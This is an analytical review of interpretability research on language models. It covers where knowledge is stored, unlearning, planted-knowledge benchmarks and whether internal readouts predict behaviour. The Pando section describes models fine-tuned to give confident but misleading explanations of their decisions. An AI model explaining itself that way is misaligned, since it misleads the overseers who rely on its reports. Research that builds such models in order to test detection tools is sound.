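Fine-tuning takes many steps, so the parts of a model that matter most for a task at the start may not be the ones that matter most at the end. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, using 15 datasets that ranged from arithmetic to factual questions. At each stage they identified the model's circuit for a task, meaning the small set of weight matrices and connections that mattered most for its answers. They measured how far the connections' effects had shifted since the start, and how similar the circuits were when identified from different samples of the same data.

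Even on tasks the model could already do well, attention components shifted much more than MLP components, and their circuits were less consistent between samples. If an ability relies mainly on attention, a map of its components can therefore become outdated during the training it is meant to guide.

To test whether such maps help anyway, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic in three ways. They updated every weight, only the 800 components in the original circuit, or 800 components chosen at random with the same mix of attention and MLP. Updating only the circuit worked better than updating everything, but no better than updating the random selection, so the benefit seems to have come from changing fewer weights. Results improved substantially when they used a circuit taken from a model that had already completed the fine-tuning. The choice of components can therefore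 matter, but this circuit can be found only after the training it was meant to guide.

Unlearning gave a slightly different result for facts than for a skill. The researchers had the model forget either biological knowledge or induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. Forgetting is one minus the accuracy on what the model should forget:

| Target | Components updated | Forgetting | Accuracy on another task |
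|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Biology | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Biology | Located | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | Located | 0.955 | 0.367 |

For induction, located components were hardly better than random ones. For biology, they beat random ones by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on the other task. Chen and colleagues call localisation's success on factual tasks an "illusion of effectiveness" because it depends on MLP components changing slowly. That seems too harsh for facts, since slow change doesn't make the identified locations any less accurate. The advantage is small, though, and updating everything preserved the other task best.

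### How entangled the knowledge is

Besides location, another internal property that might predict the side effects of unlearning is entanglement, the extent to which the knowledge to be removed shares structure with knowledge the model should keep. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested the effect of entanglement by varying only the model while keeping the data and unlearning algorithms the same.

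They trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Articles about biology could change only these reserved weights, and the model processed a tenth of the other text with the reserved weights switched off. The six models trained this way for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their steps. The longer a model trained this way, the further apart its internal states for biology and for other subjects were, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

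Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning algorithms to every model, without specifying which weights were reserved. They compared the damage to other knowledge at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With two of the algorithms, the least entangled models had about a quarter as much damage as the most entangled one. With the third, the most entangled model had only about 1.3 times as much damage as the least entangled ones, and the error ranges overlapped. With one of the first two algorithms, the amounts of damage were also very small, and the model with 20% special training did about as well as the least entangled ones.

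This is better evidence for an internal property than anything tracing has produced for individual facts, and it doesn't require finding where any fact is stored. However, entanglement may not explain the whole result, because Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training could have changed other properties of the models. Localisation is a likely one, since the method was designed to concentrate a subject in a few reserved weights.

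It is also unclear whether measuring entanglement improves on predictions made from training history alone. The special training produced the differences in entanglement, so someone who knew only the percentage of steps that used it could have predicted which models would be damaged less. The measurement could be more useful for models whose developers keep their training secret, but six models from a single recipe can't show whether it predicts damage in models trained in unrelated ways.

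## Tests in models whose storage location is known in advance

If edits at a traced layer work no better than edits elsewhere, tracing may have found the wrong layer, or it may have found the right one and the location may not matter. In an ordinary model nobody can tell which, because nobody knows where the model stores the fact. Checking one localisation method against another doesn't settle the question. If tracing and the search for knowledge neurons both point to layer 17, they might both be right, or they might both be responding to strong activity that has little to do with storage. *LACUNA* calls such a check circular, since it measures only whether the two methods agree.

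Researchers can choose where a model will store a piece of knowledge before the model learns it, by letting training on that knowledge change only certain weights.

### Sentences planted in chosen neurons

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models trained on older text. For each sentence, they picked a random set of MLP neurons across all layers. They trained only those neurons' value vectors, which the neurons add to the hidden state, until the model reproduced the sentence almost perfectly. They then ran five localisation methods on the trained model and counted how many of the changed neurons each method found.

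The table gives this share for four of the methods and for random guessing, when each could name as many neurons as the researchers had changed. In GPT-2 XL, 1% is about 3,000 neurons.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, 1% changed | GPT-2 XL, 0.1% changed | Pythia-6.9B, 1% changed | Pythia-6.9B, 0.1% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.7% | 47.5% | 36.8% | 46.4% |
| Slimming | 19.3% | 35.4% | 39.9% | 48.5% |
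| Integrated gradients | 4.3% | 13.8% | 12.8% | 29.3% |
| Activation size | 2.1% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 34.0% |
| Random guess | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Hard Concrete and Slimming come from research on shrinking networks. Both adjust many neurons at once to find a small set that is enough to reproduce the sentence. Integrated gradients, the score Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, beats chance in every setting, but in GPT-2 XL with 1% of neurons changed, it misses more than 95% of the changed neurons. So if a researcher relied on it and found that location predicts nothing, the result would be weak evidence about location, because the score may have missed the neurons that store the knowledge.

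Even the best methods miss more than half of the neurons chosen for storage. Some of the missed neurons may not matter, because training could change all the chosen neurons but may not have required them all. Chang and colleagues suggest that choosing fewer neurons reduces this problem, and the methods did find a larger share of the neurons in smaller sets.

A second test used passages that the models had memorised in ordinary training, whose true location is unknown. Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons each method selected and measured how many of the passage's tokens the model still predicted correctly. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons chosen by Hard Concrete lowered this accuracy by 57.7 percentage points for the target passage and by 14.7 for other memorised passages. For integrated gradients, the drops were 32.3 and 4.9 points. The methods ranked in the same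 order as in the planted test, which suggests that success with planted sentences is some evidence of success with ordinary memories.

The damage to other passages may occur because the method is imprecise or because the model uses the same neurons for several passages. In GPT-2 XL, removing one postal address often damaged other addresses, which fits either explanation. Removing neurons from nearly all layers erased a passage more effectively than removing the same number from any single layer except layer 1, where removal damaged everything. Ordinary memories therefore seem to be spread across layers.

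### Personal data in random weights

Training on one sentence with everything else frozen is unlike the way a model normally learns. *LACUNA* comes closer to normal training by mixing the planted knowledge with general text. The researchers took 1,200 invented people, each with details such as an email address, phone number, birth city and driver's licence number, and divided them into six groups. They assigned each group a random, non-overlapping 5% of the weights outside the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer blocks.

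They then continued training two partly trained models, OLMo-2 with 1 billion weights and OLMo-3 with 7 billion. When a text described someone in group 1, the model processed it with all its weights, but the researchers updated only group 1's weights. General text could update all the weights. The training data contained 4.3 billion tokens of general text, 1.4 billion about the invented people and 2 billion of questions and answers about them.

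On four tests of general ability, the models scored about the same as they had before the planting and as models that had learned the personal data without restrictions. The largest change was 4%, for the 7-billion-parameter model on one set of science questions, and the trend reversed on a harder set. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell from the finished weights whether they had been part of the restricted training. It scored 0.485 on a measure where guessing scores 0.438, so the weights showed no obvious sign of the planting.

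Models trained with restricted updates recalled less of the personal data than models trained without restrictions, so the researchers kept only people whose details the restricted models could recall. For each of the four kinds of detail, they chose 100 people for the model to forget and 100 for it to remember. The people to forget came from three of the groups, whose weights together make up 15% of the eligible weights.

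### How well unlearning methods hit the target

The researchers scored each weight by how much the unlearning method changed it, or by how far the change reversed what the weight had learned. Localisation precision is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups scores higher than a random weight from outside them. A method that ignores location gets 0.5. The researchers tried several ways of scoring and reported the one that gave each method the highest precision.

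They tested three methods. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT, edits early and middle MLP layers in a way meant to protect other facts. MemFlex uses gradients to choose the parts of the network where forgetting and remembering require different changes. SimNPO trains the model further without choosing a location. For comparison, an "oracle" called OracleGrad received the true list of weights and changed only those, using a simple objective that raises the loss on data to forget and lowers it on data to keep.

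The table shows the results for forgetting email addresses. All columns except the last are for the smaller model. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Method | Precision | Tokens still right, data to forget | Tokens right, data to keep | MMLU change (points) | MMLU change, 7 billion weights (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
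| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 | −1.5 |

Precision barely changes for the other details or in the larger model. SimNPO's small advantage over chance isn't specific to the people it should forget. Its precision rises from 0.515 to 0.519 if the weights for the people it should remember also count as correct targets.

A two-weight example shows how a method can remove an answer while missing its location. Suppose a memory returns $w_1 + w_2$, and the weights start at $(-3, 3)$, so it returns 0. Training can change only $w_1$ and must make the memory return 4, so the weights become $(1, 3)$. The final weights alone don't show that only $w_1$ changed. To bring the output back to 0, gradient descent lowers both weights equally, because both affect the output equally, and ends at $(-1, 1)$. $w_1$ has kept half of what it learned, but the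 change to $w_2$ offsets it. If later training moves $w_2$ back to 3, the memory returns 2, so half of the answer comes back. An oracle that changes only $w_1$ restores $(-3, 3)$, so none of the learned change remains.

To see whether erased details come back in real models, the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned models to answer questions about other invented people. They then asked about each forgotten person 200 times and counted the people whose details appeared at least once. Many email addresses returned after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and fewest after the oracle. But for phone and licence numbers, SimNPO prevented recovery as well as the oracle did, despite its near-chance precision. The larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex, though the researchers regard this as an isolated exception.

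### What knowing the location adds

The oracle's clearest advantage was its smaller side effects. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail, while the oracle never lowered them by more than 1.5 points. Other methods sometimes removed more of the targeted information. After the oracle removed phone numbers, the smaller model still got 6.3% of the tokens right, compared with 1.7% after SimNPO and 1.5% after MemFlex. But no other method combined thorough forgetting with so little damage across all four kinds of detail.

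In these models, then, knowing where training put the data lets someone predict which weights an engineer can change to remove it easily. The near-zero value of tracing for individual edits is therefore weaker evidence against location, because it may reflect poor tools. Location didn't help Qian and colleagues choose where to unlearn, although they also knew where their invented facts were. But an adapter and a model's own weights are not equally easy to change, and this difference may have outweighed location. *LACUNA*'s groups are random samples of the same matrices, so no group should be easier to change than another, and location is the main difference between them.

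It is unclear how much of the oracle's success comes from having the right weights, because it also used a different objective from the other methods and changed far fewer weights than SimNPO. A fair control would apply the oracle's objective to a random 15% of the weights, but *LACUNA* doesn't include one. The control is important because random selections did as well as the located circuit in Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning test.

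The researchers chose the list of weights as a training setting, so it is also part of the training history. Anyone with a record of the training could use it without examining the network. To count towards the predictive increment, a localisation method would have to recover the list from the finished model. The oracle gives an idea of what such a method might achieve.

### A target that is hard to find

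None of the three methods had much chance of scoring above 0.5. Because the researchers picked the weights one by one at random, every eligible matrix contains about the same share of each group. No layer or neuron is the right one to find, so a method that chooses between layers would score 0.5 however well it worked on other models. *LACUNA* also didn't run causal tracing, and for AlphaEdit it used the range of layers that earlier work had recommended.

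They had also tried planting the data in whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised it about equally well. A benchmark built that way would be a fairer test of existing localisation methods, including Hard Concrete, which did well on Chang and colleagues' planted neurons.

Scattered weights may be a poor model of ordinary storage in another way. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorised the data well enough to use. Lack of space can't explain this, because 2% of the larger model is over a hundred million weights. At two bits per weight, an estimate Smith and colleagues cite, these could hold tens of megabytes, far more than the personal details of 200 people. It seems that training could not make good use of so few scattered weights while general text kept changing the whole network. If learning works better with more weights to adjust, there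 is no reason to expect ordinary training to store a fact in a compact place. *LACUNA* accepts that storage in ordinary models may not be very localised.

Some types of knowledge are also easier to isolate than others. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a small model on simple stories and repeated some of the text 128 times. When the repeated text was a random string of tokens, integrated gradients could find neurons whose removal made the model forget it with little other damage. The method was less successful when the repeated text was an ordinary story. They also proved, for a simplified linear network, that gradient descent tends to memorise natural text by reusing the features that support general ability. A licence number is closer to a random string than to a story, so *LACUNA*'s data may be easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge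 than a fact such as the location of the Space Needle.

### Models trained to keep knowledge in one place

Some developers want to be able to remove a model's dangerous or private knowledge in one piece, and several recent methods train models for this purpose. These methods also provide known storage locations on a larger scale, though the resulting models may not work like ordinary ones.

Ghosal and colleagues first let repeated stories update only a reserved set of MLP neurons, and all other text update only the rest. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one, and removing the reserved neurons harmed its performance on new text, more so as training went on. The other neurons had learned while the reserved ones were active and had come to depend on them. So even when the storage location is known exactly, removing it may harm the rest of the model.

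In their alternative, memorization sinks, every training text updates a shared set of neurons and also switches on its own fixed selection from a separate pool. The whole pool is off when the model is in use. Because each pool neuron is off for most texts, other training rarely overwrites what it has learned, and the shared neurons can't rely on it. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, removing the pool closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. Performance on new text stayed close to that of an ordinary model. The remaining gap means the shared neurons still held some of the memorised text.

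In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved weights for a whole subject, much as Wybitul and colleagues did in their entanglement experiment. Switching those weights off during training on some of the other text should help prevent the kind of dependence that Ghosal and colleagues found. One 64-million-weight model learned from English and Spanish stories, with Spanish confined to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer.

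The researchers also left some of the Spanish unlabelled, so that it could update any weight. With 144 million unlabelled tokens, removing the reserved weights left the model about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. This is equivalent to about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish leaking into the other weights. Measurements of the gradients suggest that the leakage was small because, once the reserved weights specialised in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish changed them more than it changed the other weights. The researchers' rule set the storage location at first, and training then partly maintained it without labels.

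Shilov and colleagues confined biology in the same way in a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, then removed it. When they fine-tuned the model on biology, it needed 92 million tokens to match a model that had learned the subject normally. A model trained without articles on biology and related subjects needed the same number. An ordinary model that had unlearned biology with RMU, a method that scrambles internal activity on chosen topics, needed only 13 million. Confining the subject slowed general learning by about 5% to 6%. These models are very small, and the researchers measured loss on text rather than answers to questions.

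These models all learned the knowledge under special rules from the start. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead began with three large mixture-of-experts models that had learned about biology and cybersecurity in the ordinary way, and tried to move the hazardous knowledge into new experts. They added eight experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that hazardous text activated more than general text did. They then trained only the added experts on hazardous text, and trained the original experts on general text with the added ones disabled. Finally, they removed the added experts and used a light form of RMU to clean up the remaining hazardous knowledge.

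Without its added experts, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 32.4% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. Restoring the experts, with every other weight unchanged, raised this to 80.8%, while MMLU rose by only 2.9 points. After further general fine-tuning, the model without the added experts scored 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for a model treated with RMU alone. But Jin and colleagues kept the added experts in place during this fine-tuning and removed them afterwards, so the experts could absorb anything the model relearned, which couldn't happen if someone fine-tuned the released model without them.

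Before the clean-up, removing the added experts from Intern-S2, another of the models, lowered its biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left the score at 78.9%, so the added experts did hold some of the biology knowledge. Yet the model kept 72% of its advantage over guessing, so the relocation was incomplete. Some of the knowledge was probably in the attention layers and other parts that were kept fixed during the relocation, and some remained in the original experts.

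## Whether internal readouts predict behaviour on new inputs better than behavioural tests do

Removing a model's added experts shows that its answers about biology depend on them, but not how it will answer a new question. Predictions about new answers are easier to score for rules than for single facts, because a model that has learned a rule applies it to any number of new inputs, and each one tests the prediction again. With a single fact, such as where the Space Needle is, we can test only whether the model recalls it.

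### Two rules that fit the same brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. The true strings were properly nested, like `(())`. The false ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like `()))`. A model could therefore label every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting each kind of bracket. The training data contained no strings on which the two rules disagree, such as `())(`, which has two brackets of each kind but closes one before opening it.

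All 270 models labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. The researchers then gave them 1,000 strings that the counting rule and the nesting rule label differently. Sixty-six models followed the counting rule every time, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 labelled strings by whether the first bracket was an opening one. The rest were less consistent.

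Some of this variation came from training settings, such as the number of layers and the weight decay, which controls how strongly training pushes weights towards zero. But even models trained on the same data that differed only in their random starting weights, or only in the order of the strings, could be more than 90 percentage points apart in how often they followed the nesting rule.

To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention heads while it processed familiar strings. Each head assigns weights to the earlier positions in a string, which determine how much information it takes from each. In `()))`, closing brackets outnumber opening ones from the third position onwards, which breaks the nesting rule. Some heads gave all such positions more weight than the other positions, or gave all of them less. Li and colleagues counted a head as hierarchical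 if it did this for at least 80% of the relevant strings.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to follow the nesting rule for most of the new strings. Only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head, so checking for a head missed about a third of them. No one-layer model had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

A separate analysis tested predictions for models that had played no part in fitting the predictor. The scores are AUROCs, here the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other model:

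| Information used | Held-out models chosen at random | Held-out training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the predictor had been trained on models with the same settings, those settings alone predicted the rule better than the attention heads did. With unfamiliar settings, predictions from the settings were hardly better than chance, but the heads still helped. Li and colleagues did not score the settings and the heads together, so these figures do not show how much the heads improve on a prediction from the settings alone. However, in settings that produced both kinds of behaviour, models with hierarchical heads typically followed the nesting rule more often than models without them, which suggests that the heads add some information that the settings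 lack.

A second experiment used 79 models with the same settings but different random seeds, which turned statements into questions. Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front works for most statements, but "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" requires moving "does", the main clause's auxiliary. In 59 models, an early attention head put substantial weight on the main clause's auxiliary in familiar sentences. About 45 of these models followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, as did about 8 of the other 20.

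Someone who knew only the shared training settings could do no better than guess "main clause" for every model, which would be right for about 53 of the 79. Predicting from the attention head would be right for about 57, a gain of 5 percentage points. The gain is small, but it shows that an internal readout can detect an effect of the seed that no summary of the data could contain.

### A sign that need not carry the rule

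Some of these heads work against the rule they predict. Li and colleagues tested the heads' effect in the bracket models by forcing every head to spread its attention equally. Models with heads that consistently favoured the rule-breaking positions in the new strings then followed the nesting rule less often. Other hierarchical heads favoured those positions only when the string also ended with too many closing brackets, and models with heads of this kind followed the nesting rule more often once their attention was flattened.

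This reversal depends on classifying heads by what they do on the new strings. When Li and colleagues classified them on familiar strings, which are all a forecast can use, flattening the attention of either kind tended to weaken the nesting rule. The sentence models give clearer evidence. Disabling the heads that favoured the main verb changed how often the models followed the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average, so the heads predicted the rule even though the models did not appear to need them. A useful readout may therefore be a by-product of what a model has learned rather than the trace that produces its answers.

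Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, reported from a bracket task that observation alone could predict behaviour on new inputs. Many researchers are more sceptical. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that attention patterns meet none of these criteria. The bracket models are a counterexample on prediction, but they were a favourable case because the researchers knew both candidate rules in advance.

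A behavioural test would also have been very easy here, since a few strings like `())(` would soon show which rule a bracket model followed. Li and colleagues excluded such tests because they wanted to forecast behaviour before seeing any of it. That aim is reasonable when nobody knows which unfamiliar inputs will cause trouble, but it means their results compare the heads with training settings, not with behavioural tests.

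### Predicting when an answer will be wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, compared internal readouts with a behavioural method. They tried to predict whether a model's answer to a given prompt was right, working mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The five tasks were picking out the name that a sentence doesn't repeat, deciding whether a price lies within a range, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction not to recognise passages from Harry Potter.

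Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts with a hypothesis about how the model does the task. One such hypothesis is that the model names a city's country by first working out the country and then expressing it. The researchers used prompts the model had answered correctly to search for a part of the hidden state that carries the country, and found it in layers 13 and 14 at the last token of the city's name. Meng and colleagues located facts in the same kind of place in GPT-2 XL.

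Suppose the model answers "France" for Lyon. The method copies the country part of Lyon's hidden state into runs on other cities. If those runs then produce "France" too, the model has probably computed the country in its usual way, and the method predicts that the answer for Lyon is right. If the copied part has no consistent effect, the model probably reached its answer some other way, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

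The behavioural rival was the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own answer. Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on hidden states chosen without regard to their role in the task. They then changed the prompts in ways that should not matter, such as writing prices in another currency. The table gives AUROCs for six of the ten changes, with the best version of each rival:

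| Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names in the sentences | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City prompts in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.812 | 0.939 |
| Different example cities | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
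| Distracting extra option in exams | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.810 |
| Reworded Harry Potter prompts | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation scored highest for eight of the ten changes and averaged 13.84% above earlier methods. Its lead was less consistent on unchanged prompts. For exam questions, confidence scored 0.810 and simulation 0.785. This is probably because law and algebra questions have little in common beyond their format, so the researchers could describe only a small part of what the model does.

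In the city task, the advantage depends on the prompt. Huang and colleagues gave the model two example cities from a single country before asking about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model got 89% of its answers right, and the best confidence score (0.933) about equalled simulation (0.932). Examples from Suriname reduced the model's accuracy to 72%. Confidence then scored only 0.739, while simulation stayed at 0.931.

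In Huang and colleagues' results for cities, simulation did better than confidence on ordinary prompts as well (0.924 against 0.836), even though they advise using confidence for tasks that depend mainly on memorised facts. The city task is therefore some of the best evidence that a readout from the place where a model retrieves a fact can help predict whether it gets that fact right.

However, some parts of earlier layers predicted errors poorly, even though swapping them between prompts strongly affected the answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these parts easily whether or not it then answers correctly.

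The comparison also favours simulation because simulation uses more computation. Measuring confidence takes one run of the model, whereas simulation takes one for each prompt that receives the copied state. With the same number of runs, a behavioural test could consist of asking the question in many different wordings and checking whether the answers agree. Huang and colleagues did not include such a test, and it might well have detected some of the same unreliable answers.

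### Models that explain themselves, or mislead

In April 2026, Zhong and colleagues, who proved the limit on predictive gain, published Pando, an experiment that gives every predictor the same observed answers. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. The decisions were whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film and whether a request violated a policy. Each input had ten fields, such as a car's colour, price and condition, and each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of them. A one-field rule might be to buy the car if it is used.

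A third of the models also learned to give the true reasons for their decisions. Another third learned to give confident explanations based on fields that played no part in the rule, and the rest had no training in giving explanations.

A predictor saw a model's decisions on ten randomly chosen inputs and had to predict its decisions on 90 others. GPT-5.1 read the ten cases and wrote down a rule, which GPT-4.1 then applied to the new inputs. In some versions, GPT-5.1 also received one extra source of information about the same ten cases. This was either the model's own explanation, obtained by starting its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because", or the output of an interpretability tool. The table shows how many new decisions each version predicted correctly:

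| Information beyond the ten decisions | No explanation training | True explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoders | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
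| None, but using a search through decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When the explanations were true, asking for them worked better than any internal tool. When they were missing or misleading, the two gradient methods did about 3 to 5 percentage points better than the ten decisions alone. RelP (relevance patching) was the better of the two. The logit lens, which converts intermediate hidden states into predicted words, gave no reliable benefit. Neither did sparse autoencoders or circuit tracing, which tries to map the steps between input and output.

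Questioning was the better single source, but Zhong and colleagues did not test whether RelP adds anything to a true explanation, because each version of the predictor received only one extra source. A predictor with both might have scored above 81.8%.

The last row of the table is a more serious problem for the tools. It shows the results of a program that generated 200,000 possible decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten decisions, and combined their votes on each new input. The program used no internal information and no language model, yet it did about as well as simple gradients. RelP beat it by 2.6 points on models without explanation training and by only 0.2 points on misleading ones. The program had the advantage of considering only decision trees, which was the correct form of rule, while GPT-5.1 had to guess the form. Even so, much of the apparent benefit of using internal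 information disappears when the tools are compared with a predictor that makes better use of the same ten decisions.

RelP helped most when few decisions had been observed. With three observed decisions instead of ten, it beat the version without extra information by about 10 points when explanations were missing or misleading, and the gap shrank as the number of decisions rose towards 50. RelP also improved the identification of relevant fields more than the prediction of decisions. For four-field rules, the score for naming the relevant fields was 56.7% with RelP and 34.0% without it, but prediction accuracy was only 3.6 points higher with RelP. Even when GPT-5.1 has identified price as relevant, it still has to work out the price at which the decision changes.

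An AI agent also spent about 25 hours trying to improve on these methods. It tested 78 variants, including ones based on sparse autoencoders, attention weights and hidden states, and found no new source of useful information. Its final version combined RelP with the model's explanation and a list of candidate rules, and scored 82.7% on the car decisions, against 80.7% for RelP.

### What the gradients measure

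Zhong and colleagues explain the difference between the tools by what each one responds to. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and let $e_t$ be the list of numbers that represents token $t$ of the input. The simple gradient method gives each token the score

$$s_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert$$

and adds up the scores for the tokens in each field. A field gets a high total if a small change to it would strongly affect the decision. RelP uses modified rules for passing this information back through the network. For one car judged by the rule about used cars, RelP gave the car's condition a score of 7.85, its price 6.82 and its colour 0.91.

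The researchers then measured what these scores depended on, using five of the fields in the car models. Whether the rule used a field accounted for about 56% of the variance in RelP's scores, 19% for simple gradients, and 2% for the logit lens. The identity of the field accounted for 47% of the variance in the logit lens scores. These scores therefore reflect how the model represents "brand" or "condition" in general much more than which of them determines its decisions.

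One of the sparse autoencoder readouts has the same weakness. On average, the descriptions of its active features mentioned the car's condition 123 times when the rule used it and 110 times when the rule ignored it. The tool correctly detects that the model represents the car's condition, but the model represents it whether or not the rule uses it.

A gradient is unusual among internal readouts because it describes behaviour, specifically how the output would change if the input changed. One could also find this out by changing the input and running the model. For a one-field rule, it would be enough to take one car, switch each of the five two-valued fields, and set each of the five numerical fields to its lowest and then its highest value. At least one of those 15 changes would alter the decision and reveal the field that matters. Zhong and colleagues determined which fields truly mattered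 in a similar way, by changing each one 10,000 times and watching the output.

The success of gradients is therefore weak evidence that the network stores traces, and no evidence that they are localised. The scores describe the input fields, and would be the same whether the rule was stored in one layer or across the whole network. Gradients provide information that would otherwise take many more queries to get.

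### Making the comparison fair

Equal numbers of queries do not guarantee a fair test, because ten queries with gradients contain far more information about the model's behaviour than ten without them. Anyone who can compute gradients can also run the model as often as they like, so a limit on queries makes sense only if each query uses a lot of resources or the worrying inputs are hard to find. Otherwise, the behavioural predictor should get as much computing time as the internal one and choose its own queries. Pando's predictors had to use random queries, and Zhong and colleagues name chosen queries as a natural next step.

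The held-out cases must also differ systematically from the original data. In the bracket experiment, training settings looked like the best predictor until the test used settings the predictor hadn't seen. Confidence in Llama's answers about cities looked as good a predictor as simulation until the examples became unusual. Holding out a random part of the same data would have missed both changes.

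Researchers should start with a baseline that uses its information well, as the tree search did in Pando, and then add the readout to it, as Hewitt and colleagues did in their corrected measure. Huang and colleagues scored confidence and simulation separately, so their results don't show whether the two detect the same wrong answers.

Another check is to give the predictor readouts that should be useless. Readouts from a copy of the model saved before it learned the rule would show how much of the result comes from the tool's general tendencies, such as mentioning a car's condition whatever the rule. Readouts from a copy with random weights would show how much comes from the input alone. Researchers could also shuffle readouts between models that learned different rules. If predictions are still just as accurate, the readouts contributed nothing specific to the model being predicted.

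In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) used similar controls for models that predict from tables of data. They turned each explanation into a predictor by adding up the effects it assigned to the features, fitting only an overall level, and measured how well this predictor reproduced the model's outputs on unseen data. Some explanations first needed smoothing, so the researchers also tested smoothing the model's outputs directly. Smoothing alone did worse than every explanation method, so it can't fully account for their accuracy.

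They also deliberately damaged explanations to test which quality measures would detect the damage. Two common measures, complexity and sparseness, gave the damaged explanation a better score than the intact one. An explanation can therefore score better on such measures while being worse at predicting what the model does.

### A rival with the training data

None of these experiments gave the rival predictor the full training history. In Pando, doing so would have changed the result. Each model learned its rule from 100,000 labelled examples, from which anyone could recover the rule almost exactly. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that agreed with their rule on more than 95% of new inputs. Someone with the training examples could therefore expect to predict at least about 95% of a typical model's decisions, while RelP predicted about 80%. A readout could do better than the training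 examples only by identifying the few inputs on which a model departs from its rule, and nobody tested whether any tool can do this.

The bracket models' training examples fit both rules, so even a perfect summary of the data would not determine which rule a model learned. However, Li and colleagues' historical predictor used only three settings and had no information about the order of the strings, which also affected the outcome. A predictor given that order and the random starting weights could in principle replay the training, which would take little compute for models this small. It is still unknown whether a shorter summary of the order would predict the rule as well as the attention heads do.

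Llama's training data is not public. With a model whose training data is public, researchers could count how often each city appeared with its country and use these counts, along with the model's confidence, to predict errors. If the model mostly gets rare cities wrong, the counts might already identify many of the answers that counterfactual simulation flags. They would help less in explaining why the model fails on a city after examples from Suriname but not after examples from Vietnam, since the city's count is the same in both cases.

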